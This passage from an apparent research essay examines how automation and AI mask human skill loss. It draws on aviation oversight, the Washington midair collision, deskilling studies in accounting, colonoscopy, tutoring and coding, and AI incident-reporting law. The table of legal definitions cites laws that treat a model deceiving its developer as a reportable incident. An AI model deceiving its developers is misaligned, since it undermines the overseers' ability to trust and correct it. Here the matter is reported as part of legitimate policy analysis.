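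Even then the FAA did not know how much practice pilots were getting. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, reports that FAA officials estimated automation was in use 90% of the time but conceded that no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Two members of Congress had requested the audit after several accidents, including Asiana 214. The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81, and found that only two had analysed their data to see how much their pilots used the autopilot.

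None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes stated how long pilots had to practise flying by hand. Only 5 of the 19 simulator plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned pilot monitoring, the work of watching the flight path, the automation and the other pilot. Monitoring had failed on Asiana 214. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess this skill beyond listening for the pilots' spoken call-outs.

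In its January 2013 safety alert, the FAA had urged airlines to promote hand flying, but it had not determined whether they did. Two of the nine airlines discouraged it under normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Its senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. The FAA had also introduced more than 1,550 precise satellite-guided procedures that rely on automation. These save fuel and let more aircraft share the same airspace, but they further reduce opportunities for hand flying.

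In a study that the Flight Safety Foundation published in 2010, Michael Gillen tested 30 experienced US airline pilots on basic instruments, the ones that would remain if the automation failed. The FAA's standard required a 4 on a five-point scale, but the pilots' average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs. Yet 80% of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet.

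The audit suggests one explanation for how working pilots could fall so far below a standard they had to meet to keep their jobs. The FAA's requirements let pilots use varying levels of automation during their checks, and an examiner told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can". Passing a check may therefore be weak evidence of how well a pilot performs with the automation switched off.

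Gillen's study is better evidence that the pilots were weak at flying on basic instruments, and overestimated their skill, than that their skill had declined. He tested one group at one time, so his scores do not prove that the pilots had once been better, and some of them may never have flown well this way.

Two NASA studies by Stephen Casner and colleagues help show where the weakness lies. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), they gave pilots emergencies in the predictable form common in airline training, and then in less predictable conditions closer to a real flight. Summarizing the result, the auditors warned that responses learned in training may not carry over well to real flights. The BEA had made the same criticism of the exercises that the crew of flight 447 had practised.

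The auditors highlighted pilots' difficulty, reported in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), with the thinking that goes with manual flying. Pilots sometimes struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position and to recognize that an instrument had failed. This fits Bainbridge's account and the NTSB investigator's explanation of Asiana 214. A smooth take-off or landing by hand is therefore poor evidence that a pilot could manage without automation, because it tests few of these mental skills.

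The auditors recommended that the FAA define measures of pilot monitoring that airlines could use to train and assess pilots, and that it set standards for deciding whether pilots get enough practice in manual flying. The FAA rejected such measures as the basis for training, but promised guidance on monitoring duties by January 2017. It accepted the second recommendation, but argued that its 2013 rule already met it. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough, and they issued the report with both recommendations "open and unresolved". They wanted a way to tell whether pilots had kept the skill, which proof that the FAA had required more training did not provide.

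### The warnings before the Washington collision

The difficulty of measuring skill may not fully explain why these warnings failed, because people can also overlook danger that instruments record precisely. This happened before the midair collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport on January 29, 2025, when an army helicopter on a training flight struck an airliner that was about to land, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The causes had little to do with automation or lost skill. Controllers were relying on the helicopter's crew to see the airliner and avoid it, and the crew did not see it in time.

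The helicopter was following a published river route that passed under the approach to one of the runways. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a landing airliner. The helicopter was above that limit, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

The NTSB then reviewed 944,179 commercial arrivals and departures between October 2021 and December 2024 and found 15,214 close encounters with helicopters, about one for every 62 flights (The Washington Times, 2025). An encounter counted as close if the aircraft came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically (FlightGlobal). Many were probably routine at a crowded airport, but in 85 the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. Two-thirds of those 85 happened at night, and in more than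 half the helicopter may have been above its permitted height. The collision also happened at night with the helicopter too high.

Before the midair collision near DCA, the FAA had data on risky encounters between aircraft in the area. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, in which NTSB chair Homendy presented the agency's analysis to Congress, describes an FAA system designed to identify such encounters automatically. The system generated 874 reports for the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed them largely to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near midair collision. Pilots and controllers had also reported close calls in the same airspace over the years before the accident. The FAA did not actively monitor its counts of how often aircraft came near each other, and there was no agreed definition of "too close".

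The information also did not reach the people who could have used it. Helicopter crews might never learn that they had triggered an airliner's collision-avoidance alert to climb or descend. The army did not analyse its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how often they exceeded the height limit. Its local aviation brigade had received no hazard reports from its pilots in the year before the accident.

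Some controllers did see the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of tower controllers proposed moving or removing that part of the route, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled getting no explanation for why their managers had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark the danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its charting rules used the term "hotspots" for movement on the ground.

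Homendy describes a culture in the FAA's air traffic organization in which controllers learned to "make it work" and some staff feared retaliation for raising concerns. Pilots had kept clear of each other by eye so many times that controllers came to expect it, much as safe landings had reassured Airbus and EASA about the probes. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes in the probable cause the FAA's failure to regularly review the available data and to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision.

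The controllers' proposals had led to no changes for more than a decade. The government acted on the same stretch of the route within weeks of the crash. The records already contained most of what the crash revealed about the danger, but after the crash the government could no longer defend doing nothing.

Even so, a crash does not guarantee a full response. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NTSB rejected the FAA's replies to 11 of the 33 recommendations the NTSB had made after the collision. Two months later, a National Academies committee reported that the FAA had not consistently used its safety information to spot new hazards or to check whether its fixes worked. *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026) quotes the committee's chairman, who saw weaknesses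 in how people managed risk "both prior to and since the accident".

The collision is relevant to the argument about AI because it shows that detecting a problem doesn't ensure that anyone corrects it. A society worried about losing skills to AI could measure the loss well and still fail to act if nobody was required to review the results or had the authority to respond.

### Monitoring that needs no crash

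One fair objection to this history is that it dwells on failures. Disasters are easy to count, but an accident that monitoring prevented leaves no wreckage and usually no public report. The industry has three well-established ways to find problems on ordinary flights. In flight-data monitoring, an airline analyses recordings from routine flights for deviations from normal operation. Voluntary reporting programmes let pilots and controllers describe mistakes and hazards, usually with some protection from punishment. In a line operations safety audit, trained observers sit in the cockpit and record how crews handle normal flights.

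The airspeed fault itself led to corrections without a crash. Between 1999 and 2001, several reports of unreliable airspeed on Airbus aircraft led the French regulator to commission simulator tests. It then had Airbus rewrite the procedure and add the memory items. In August 2001 it ordered airlines to replace one type of probe on the A330 by the end of 2003. That deadline came less than five years after the earliest of these reports, half the time that the American training rule took after the Colgan crash.

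But the correction was incomplete. The order let airlines choose between two replacement probes, one of which was the model that later iced up on flight 447. The regulator and Airbus provisionally closed the matter in October 2001 and did not discover that crews faced with the fault were not using the new memory items. The loop had worked as far as enforcing a change, but it lacked an effective check on whether the change had solved the problem.

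Individual companies have also responded to small warning signs. The director of Air Caraïbes ordered new probes after two incidents, without waiting for a regulator. Near Washington, one helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off collision alerts in airliners. It needed no persuading that the danger was real, and it could make the change itself. That case suggests that telling operators about their own near misses can be an easy and effective remedy, which is why the NTSB has asked the FAA to do so promptly after every such event.

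Most of these successes concerned equipment or procedures. A blocked probe causes a sudden, recognizable drop in recorded speed. Engineers can test a replacement in a wind tunnel, and airlines can install it. A fading skill leaves no such trace while the autopilot is flying, and flight-data monitoring then mainly records how well the autopilot flies, unless analysts separate out the stretches flown by hand. Voluntary reports miss the decline too, because pilots who overestimate their ability, as those in Gillen's study did, will not report it.

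Airbus did make one change aimed directly at skill. In 2014 it announced that the training course for its new A350 would devote the first simulator session to manual flying, so that pilots learned to control the aircraft before they used its automation. The auditors attributed the decision to growing awareness that pilots might be losing their manual skills, not to a particular accident, though the crashes of flight 447 and Asiana 214 had already made the concern hard to ignore. It probably also helped that the aircraft was new, so Airbus did not have to persuade airlines to retrain pilots who were already qualified on it.

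## Why skill loss stays hidden while the AI works

A pilot's fading skill leaves little trace in flight data while the autopilot is flying. Skill loss is similarly hard to see in people who work with AI, because their employers record what the person and the AI achieve together. If the AI is good, that joint result can hold steady or improve while the person gets worse. Several research teams have studied what people can do once the AI is gone. They found strong evidence that assisted results can hide what a person can do alone, but more mixed evidence that experienced people lose skill.

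### How good output hides a falling skill

An organisation gives its staff an AI system, and output rises or holds steady. The organisation measures output, such as reports filed or customers helped, because that is what it needs. The staff now do less of the task themselves, so their skill may fade. If it does, their unassisted performance (how well they do the task without the AI) falls, but nobody sees this while the AI stays on.

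A little algebra shows how complete the hiding can be. Suppose the AI gets a share *a* of cases right, and a person working alone gets a share *s* right. If the person passes on whatever the AI produces, the share of correct output, *Q*, is

Q = a

The person's skill does not appear in the equation, so it could fall from 95% to 60% without changing the output. If someone switches the AI off, *Q* equals *s*, and the whole loss appears at once.

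Most employers expect staff to check the AI's work. Let *c* be the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer catches and corrects, and assume she never spoils a correct answer. Then

Q = a + (1 − a)c

A reviewer's skill matters only when the AI is wrong. If an AI is right 98% of the time and a reviewer catches 80% of its errors, together they get 99.6% of cases right. If her skill fades until she catches only 40%, they still get 98.8% right. The errors that slip through triple, from 4 per 1,000 cases to 12, but overall accuracy falls by less than one percentage point. A manager who tracks the errors she catches would be misled further, because that count halves from 16 per 1,000 to 8, as it would if the AI had improved.

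An improvement in the AI can entirely offset the effect of a reviewer's skill loss on the output. Suppose the AI's accuracy rises from 98% to 99% while the share of its errors that the reviewer catches falls from 80% to 60%. Together they get 99.6% right both before and after. A better AI therefore makes output a worse guide to the skill of the person using it.

### Seven years of correct tax reports

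*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the whole sequence happened at a Northern European accounting firm it calls AccComp. In 2008 the firm bought software to handle the accounting for its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. This work is hard because the country's accounting and tax rules treat depreciation differently, and an accountant has to track the difference for years. The software calculated the depreciation and produced reports in the format of the tax office's form.

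The accountants said the software made no mistakes. They stopped checking its reports, although they were legally responsible for them, and rarely opened the function that explained its calculations. "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself," one of them told the researchers. The firm assigned one employee to attend outside training and pass on what it taught. It encouraged the other accountants to attend but did not require them to, and it never assessed their skills.

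The software also removed a form of outside feedback. The tax office had often queried the firm's reports when people prepared them by hand, but the queries almost stopped once the reports were clean. One accountant recalled that when a query did arrive, she pasted in the reply the software suggested. Because the reply was correct, the query didn't expose her lack of understanding, as it otherwise might have.

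In 2015 managers withdrew the software because they wanted all the firm's work on one system. They did not realise how much the software had been doing. The employee who had received the training left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between accounting and tax depreciation, a step the old software had done automatically. One accountant said they had not known the step was necessary. The firm had to call in the software company's consultants to trace the errors and correct the reports.

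For seven years the firm's reports had been correct and its managers had seen no reason to worry. The loss surfaced because of a decision about computer systems that had nothing to do with skill. The researchers also found it by luck, since they had come to ask how accountants felt about automation and arrived while the staff were struggling to work by hand. At a firm with the same problem but with its software still running, they would have heard nothing about it, so the case doesn't show how common such losses are.

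The evidence has other weaknesses. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss themselves, and those four described events from memory. Nobody had tested them in 2008 or 2015. The case also mixes deskilling with never-skilling. One of the accountants had long experience, but two others had joined around the time the software arrived and never learned the finer points of the work. The software also followed programmed rules, so it was far simpler than current AI. That probably matters little to the mechanism, which depends on the output being reliable and not on how the machine produces it.

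### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Colonoscopy allows a more exact test. Doctors perform the same procedure with and without AI, which marks suspected growths on the video screen, and clinics record how often doctors find growths. Using records from four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues found that detection without AI fell by six percentage points after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that they compared 795 unassisted procedures from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. The plausible range for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and an association between the introduction of AI and lower detection remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

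The differences between patients, or a change in the season or workload, could explain some of the drop. Once AI was in routine use, the procedures that doctors still performed without it may also have differed from the rest.

Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may still have been able to recognise a growth but searched for one less actively. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI. If that habit carried over to procedures without AI, detection would fall at once but might recover quickly, because a lapse of attention is much easier to reverse than a lost skill. A missed growth is equally bad for the patient in either case.

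A newer trial gives some support to that reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

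| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while the AI was on. Afterwards, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting point, so the researchers found no lasting loss or gain. They suggest that the doctors the Polish team measured were still using AI in other procedures, while the doctors in their own trial had stopped, and that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone.

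The trial is larger and better designed for this question, but it does not refute the Polish result. The AI did not help the experienced doctors, so they may have paid little attention to it and therefore never become dependent on it. The trial's estimate for this group also does not rule out a real decline of up to about five percentage points. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase. Individual results varied widely, with one experienced doctor's rate falling from 36.1% to 28.5% and another's nearly doubling.

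Two other studies are somewhat reassuring. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found that their detection rates without it held up. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some harm caused by the AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors whose first training included AI scored better on quality measures in later colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. The colonoscopy research makes it plausible that unassisted performance drops in the short term, but it has not proved a permanent loss.

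### Practice scores that predicted nothing

Experiments on learning show the masking more clearly, because researchers could assign people to AI at random and then take it away. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students. It took place in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a second used a version that included teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a control group had no AI. All the students then took an exam without help.

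During practice, the students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. On the exam, the ordinary chatbot's users scored 17% lower than the control group. Users of the hint-giving version did about as well as the control group, and another version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, also reports no gain for them.

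A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked the groups wrongly. The students who learned least had higher practice scores than those who worked alone, and a 127% gain in practice scores corresponded to no extra learning. The students could not have corrected the teacher's mistake. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that how much they thought they had learned did not match how they performed.

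Software engineers showed a similar gap. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 of them, mostly junior, to complete two programming tasks with a code library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library, without AI. Anthropic, the AI company that supported the work, reports average scores of 50% for the engineers who used AI and 67% for the others. The largest difference was on debugging, the skill people most need to check AI-written code.

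An employer would have seen almost none of this. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The group without AI made more errors, which would look bad in a record of their work, but the researchers think fixing those errors is probably how they learned. The four engineers who handed everything to the AI were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked the AI only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. The engineers chose their own approaches, so the more curious or able ones may simply have asked better questions.

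Both experiments measure learning, and neither shows anyone losing a skill. The students and engineers who did badly had failed to learn something, so the results are evidence of how never-skilling could begin. The experiments were also short. The engineers took their quiz minutes after finishing the tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that the result may not predict their long-term skill. But few companies have a commercial reason to publish evidence that AI assistance impairs learning, and Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, has less reason than most.

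Similarly, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) later reported that coding agents, which carry out programming tasks with less human input, raise productivity but harm understanding.

In other cases people neither gain nor lose skills by using AI. Shen and Tamkin describe research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training who used AI for data science. The consultants could do the work with the AI but not after they lost access to it, so the researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. A firm that judged by the work delivered would have overestimated how many data scientists it had.

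### People who learned from the AI

Assistance does not always produce such a gap. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Those with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those with none, and about as much as those with the tutors' hints. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which an AI coached 968 participants in empathic communication, assessing and guiding them while they did all the practising. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures, a large effect.

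The best contrary evidence from a workplace comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI tool in stages. The tool suggested replies during customer chats, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. The tool raised problems solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents.

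The tool sometimes failed for minutes or hours, and the researchers used these outages to see whether the agents had learned anything. Agents who lost the tool one month after first getting it handled chats little faster than they had before getting it. Those who lost it after three months were clearly faster than before. The improvement was concentrated among agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely, and those who usually ignored them showed no improvement during outages.

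The heaviest users gained the most, which is the opposite of what a simple theory of deskilling predicts. The nature of the job may explain why. Agents still ran the conversation, saw suggested replies modelled on the work of the company's best agents, and watched how the customer responded. They followed only 38% of suggestions on average. Even when the tool was working normally, 30% to 40% of chats received no suggestions, so agents kept practising on their own.

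The outage result is less solid than the overall productivity result. Outages were rare and did not happen at random. The agents' chats appeared to shorten by 15% to 25% during outages, compared with 10% to 15% when the AI was working. A tool is unlikely to help people more when it is switched off, so the chats during outages probably differed in kind, as the researchers acknowledge. They could also measure only chat length, and a short chat may leave the customer's problem unsolved.

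Better average results also don't mean that the experts kept their skill. Most of the benefit went to beginners, who had the most to learn. With the AI, the most skilled agents resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and received slightly lower ratings, yet they followed its suggestions more and more. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, weaker agents also improved, while customers of the top fifth of agents gave lower ratings and contacted support again more often. The agents in these comparisons had the AI on, so the declines may reflect distraction or less effort rather than lost skill. But the average hid these declines, so a company can report better service overall while the service from the people best able to work without the AI gets worse.

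The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that people keep or gain skill when they do the task themselves with guidance from the AI, and learn little or lose skill when the AI does it for them. The hint-giving chatbot and the support tool gave guidance, while the accounting software did the task. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* calls a similar explanation plausible but not directly established, because the experiments assigned people to different tools but did not control how they thought while using them.

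### From a few workplaces to a society

None of these studies measures skill loss across a society. Most cover a single session or some months, and the only one in which people relied fully on a system for years is based on the memories of four accountants. A study of one clinic or firm also cannot show that a skill is disappearing elsewhere. When AccComp's accountants could no longer do the work, the software company's consultants still could, so the skill survived in the country. For society to lose it, the consultants would also have to forget it or retire without successors.

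The chatbots in the school and programming experiments ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. Newer systems complete much longer pieces of work without help. If the explanation above is right, this shifts more jobs from the pattern seen in the support agents towards the one seen in the accountants. It also raises *a* in the equation, which makes any loss harder to see. But researchers have not yet followed a large group of workers for years while regularly testing them without the AI, so this remains an inference from small studies.

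### Why small failures do not add up to an event

Masking cannot hide every error. In the reviewer example, 12 cases in every 1,000 still went wrong, and some of those errors would harm someone. But because these errors are scattered, they may not produce a focal event.

The Polish figures show how a serious loss can go unnoticed when it is spread across many doctors. If the fall in detection was real, 19 doctors missed growths they would previously have found in about 39 patients, or about two patients per doctor in three months. An average doctor performed 34 of these procedures, and would have found growths in about ten patients at the old rate and eight at the new one. Chance alone commonly moves such a number by two or three, so no doctor could have noticed the change from her own cases, and neither could a colleague watching her work. Researchers could see it only by pooling the records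 of four centres.

The patients could not have noticed either. Many missed growths never become cancer, and those that do may take years. By then the patient may have changed doctors, and nobody would connect the case with one at another hospital. A crash such as that of flight 447 kills all its victims in one place on one day, so nobody needs statistics to learn that something went wrong.

Each small failure also has a more obvious explanation than a loss of skill. If a patient develops cancer two years after a clear colonoscopy, the bowel may have been badly prepared, or a fold may have hidden the growth. Either explanation may well be correct. Skill loss makes misses more frequent, but no one can tell from a single miss whether it would have happened anyway. Similarly, a manager can blame a software bug on a deadline, or a bad contract clause on a tired lawyer, without ever being clearly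 wrong.

Air crashes also have immediate explanations that an investigation could stop at. For Air France flight 447, it was that ice had blocked the airspeed probes. The BEA, the French air accident investigator, looked further because it could spend three years on one crash, but no one investigates a wrong depreciation figure for that long.

When AI is involved in an error, the most obvious explanation is often that the AI made a mistake. If it drafts a wrong dosage and a pharmacist fails to notice, the hospital can record an AI error and ask the supplier to fix it. The fix is useful, but it doesn't improve the pharmacist's ability to spot errors, and the pharmacist will now get less practice because there are fewer errors to catch. Airlines and regulators made a similar choice before the crash of flight 447, when they worked on the probes but didn't address the crews' skills.

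AccComp nearly hid its own loss of skill in this way. Its accountants wanted the firm to add the missing automatic functions to the new system. Managers resisted because they thought the accountants should have the skill themselves, and they made training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants were clearly improving. If the managers had restored the functions instead, the reports would have been correct again, but the accountants would have been no better at the work.

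### When the loss comes into view

The AI masks a person's loss of skill until the person has to work without the AI, or until someone recognises a mistake the AI has made. Even then, the loss may go unnoticed.

An organisation usually learns little from a short outage. Staff expect to be slower without their tools, so they blame the delay on the outage rather than on lost skill. Some work can also wait until the system returns. Brynjolfsson's team could learn something from outages only because the company had records of how fast each agent worked before the AI arrived. An organisation that has used AI from the start has no such records, so it cannot tell whether its staff are worse than they used to be.

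A long outage across many organisations, however, could turn years of unnoticed skill loss into a focal event within a day, if thousands of people depended on the same AI system and all lost it at once. This is a weakness in premise 4, the claim that diffuse erosion under AI has no counterpart to a crash. But the event would come late, because its timing would depend on when the system failed, and skill could have been declining for any length of time before that.

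The AI's mistakes reveal the loss of skill only if someone recognizes them, which takes some of the skill that may be fading. Some of the Turkish students copied the chatbot's wrong answers onto their practice sheets because they did not understand the material well enough to object. Even people who have the skill may not use it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites evidence of clinicians who made a correct judgement, then changed their minds after an AI gave them wrong advice.

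Outsiders may notice errors that the software's users miss. At AccComp, the accountants missed the mismatches, but they were spotted by the tax office and the clients, who could still tell that the balance sheets were wrong. If the tax office had come to rely on its own software in the same way, and that software had not been built to look for this error, the false figures could have stayed in the accounts.

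## Who investigates AI harms, and why gradual ones fall outside

The tax office and clients who queried AccComp's balance sheets wanted correct figures, and nobody had asked them to find out why the accountants could no longer produce them. After an air crash, the law assigns a named body to find out why it happened. The duty to report or investigate an AI harm usually depends on whether the harm counts as an "incident", and most definitions of an incident describe something that happens at a particular time.

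### Six definitions

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of news reports about AI failures, defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. A similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository (for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), requires a "sudden" event that becomes public. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an incident more broadly, as an "event, circumstance or series of events" that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several listed harms.

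*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares legal definitions and finds that they tend to be narrower. The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents". California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. New York's RAISE Act adopted California's definition, replacing an earlier version that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

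| Definition | What has to happen | Does unrealised harm count? |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | An alleged harm or near-harm event | Yes |
| AIAAIC | A sudden public event, such as a loss or crisis | Yes |
| OECD | An event, circumstance or series of events that leads to harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | No |
| EU AI Act | An incident or malfunction that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | No |
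| SB 53 and RAISE | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk | Only in the case of deception |

### The reporting duties in force in December 2026

The AI Act's main reporting duty applies to almost no systems yet. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning about it, or within ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's general start date was August 2, 2026, but in July the European Union adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, that postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems with certain listed uses,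 including some in education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The amendment does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, so the duty to report arguably began in August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, however, gives the two later dates for the reporting duty too. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because a company can hardly report on its high-risk systems before the rules that identify them apply.

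Some high-risk systems may remain exempt for much longer. If a system is already on the market at the start date, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption also applies to new copies of an old model. A private hospital could therefore buy an AI system in 2030 that the reporting duty does not cover, as long as the design had not changed significantly since 2028.

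Two narrower duties do apply. Providers of general-purpose models that the EU considers a systemic risk must report serious incidents to its AI Office. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In California, frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

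Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that New York's law applies only from 2027, and that the two state laws affect only a handful of developers and do not require public disclosure. As of May 2026, they found no jurisdiction besides the EU and these two states that required AI incidents to be reported.

### A hospital network under each definition

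Suppose a hospital network performs 20,000 colonoscopies a year, with AI available for all but 1,000 of them. At first, doctors working without it find growths in 30% of patients. As they come to depend on the AI, this rate falls by one percentage point a year, while their results with the AI hold steady. By the fifth year, about 50 of the 1,000 patients leave with a growth that the same doctors would once have found.

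The AIID might accept the case even though nothing in those five years looks like an event. Its editors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred, and some entries cover many occurrences. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases of chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm, they found 12 entries from 2025, together representing between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Some entries summarised a warning or a company's statement instead of one person's experience. So the network's falling detection rate could probably become an entry, but only if someone measured it and the press reported it.

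The AIAAIC definition excludes the decline because it is not sudden. The definition would also exclude the decline for as long as only the hospital knew the figures.

The OECD definition could include the decline. Dependence on the AI is a "circumstance", and the missed growths are a "series of events". The definition covers the use of an AI system as well as its malfunction, and it covers indirect harm to the health of groups of people. The OECD's reporting framework also lists overreliance as a possible cause. But the harm must have happened, so the decline would not qualify in a year when no patient suffered from it. The OECD's monitor also finds cases by scanning news reports, and reporters are unlikely to notice a fall of one point.

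The AI Act would not require a report in this case. The AI has not malfunctioned, and it is hard to call five years of slightly worse examinations an incident. The duty to report falls on the company that sells the AI, which may never see what doctors do when the system is off. The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of a serious incident, and in a slow decline there is no obvious day when that happens. Even if a patient died, Article 73 would not require a report, because for AI that is itself a medical device it covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries are covered by the EU's medical device rules.

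Those device rules do require manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain minor incidents and expected side effects, if it could significantly change the balance of a device's benefits and risks. This is probably the closest existing law comes to covering the hospital's problem. But the rule concerns problems with the device, so a doctor's poorer performance without the device would count only if regulators treated it as a side effect.

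SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not cover the case. The colonoscopy system is probably not a frontier model. Even if it were, nobody has stolen it or lost control of it, it has not deceived anyone, and 50 missed growths are not the kind of catastrophe these laws address.

The hospital is also a relatively easy case, because lost skill there eventually injures someone. An accountant who can no longer calculate depreciation has suffered none of the harms on the OECD's list, and her client suffers none until the accounts are wrong. So even the broadest definition covers the consequences of lost skill but not the loss itself. If skills can fall below a recovery threshold before the consequences appear, a report triggered by harm may come too late to restore them.

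### What the incident records leave out

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. They warn that harms that build up without a single triggering event, such as the loss of critical thinking, are unlikely to appear in either database. They left out the OECD's monitor, partly because it defined incidents more broadly.

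This gap can distort the picture of who is harmed. In most of the 499 incidents, the victims were people who had not used the AI, such as the targets of deepfakes. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, more than any other cause. Lost skill, by contrast, mostly affects the AI's users, who often get good results from it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that cumulative harms of this kind could change the balance of benefits and harms for users over time.

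A broader definition does not solve the problem if the reports still come from the news. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. Their list of possible harms included loss of creativity, erosion of service quality and loss of productivity, but they assigned no incidents to these categories. They recorded only one individual harm and one wider harm per incident, so less prominent harms could have gone uncounted. But they also conclude that slow harms such as dependency rarely produce an event that anyone can report.

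Incident records do include some gradual harms. Jiao and colleagues classified 79 incidents as addiction or compulsive use, the most common type of psychological harm in their data. One case they describe in detail is that of a 14-year-old who talked with a companion chatbot for months before he died by suicide. They point out that no single message in such a relationship has to break a safety rule. The harm was gradual but counted as an incident because of the death, and skill loss seldom ends in anything so visible.

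Sidhu and colleagues suggest that when an incident's effects are diffuse, the companies that build or use the AI may be unable to detect it, which leaves detection to the people affected. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system can detect the harm if she learns of the refusal and suspects the AI, but a patient whose growth was missed believes that the examination went well. Sidhu and colleagues also list as an unsolved problem how to count one model's harm when that harm is spread across many people or separate uses. A regulator would have to decide whether the hospital's 50 patients were one incident, 50 incidents or none.

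### Who investigates now

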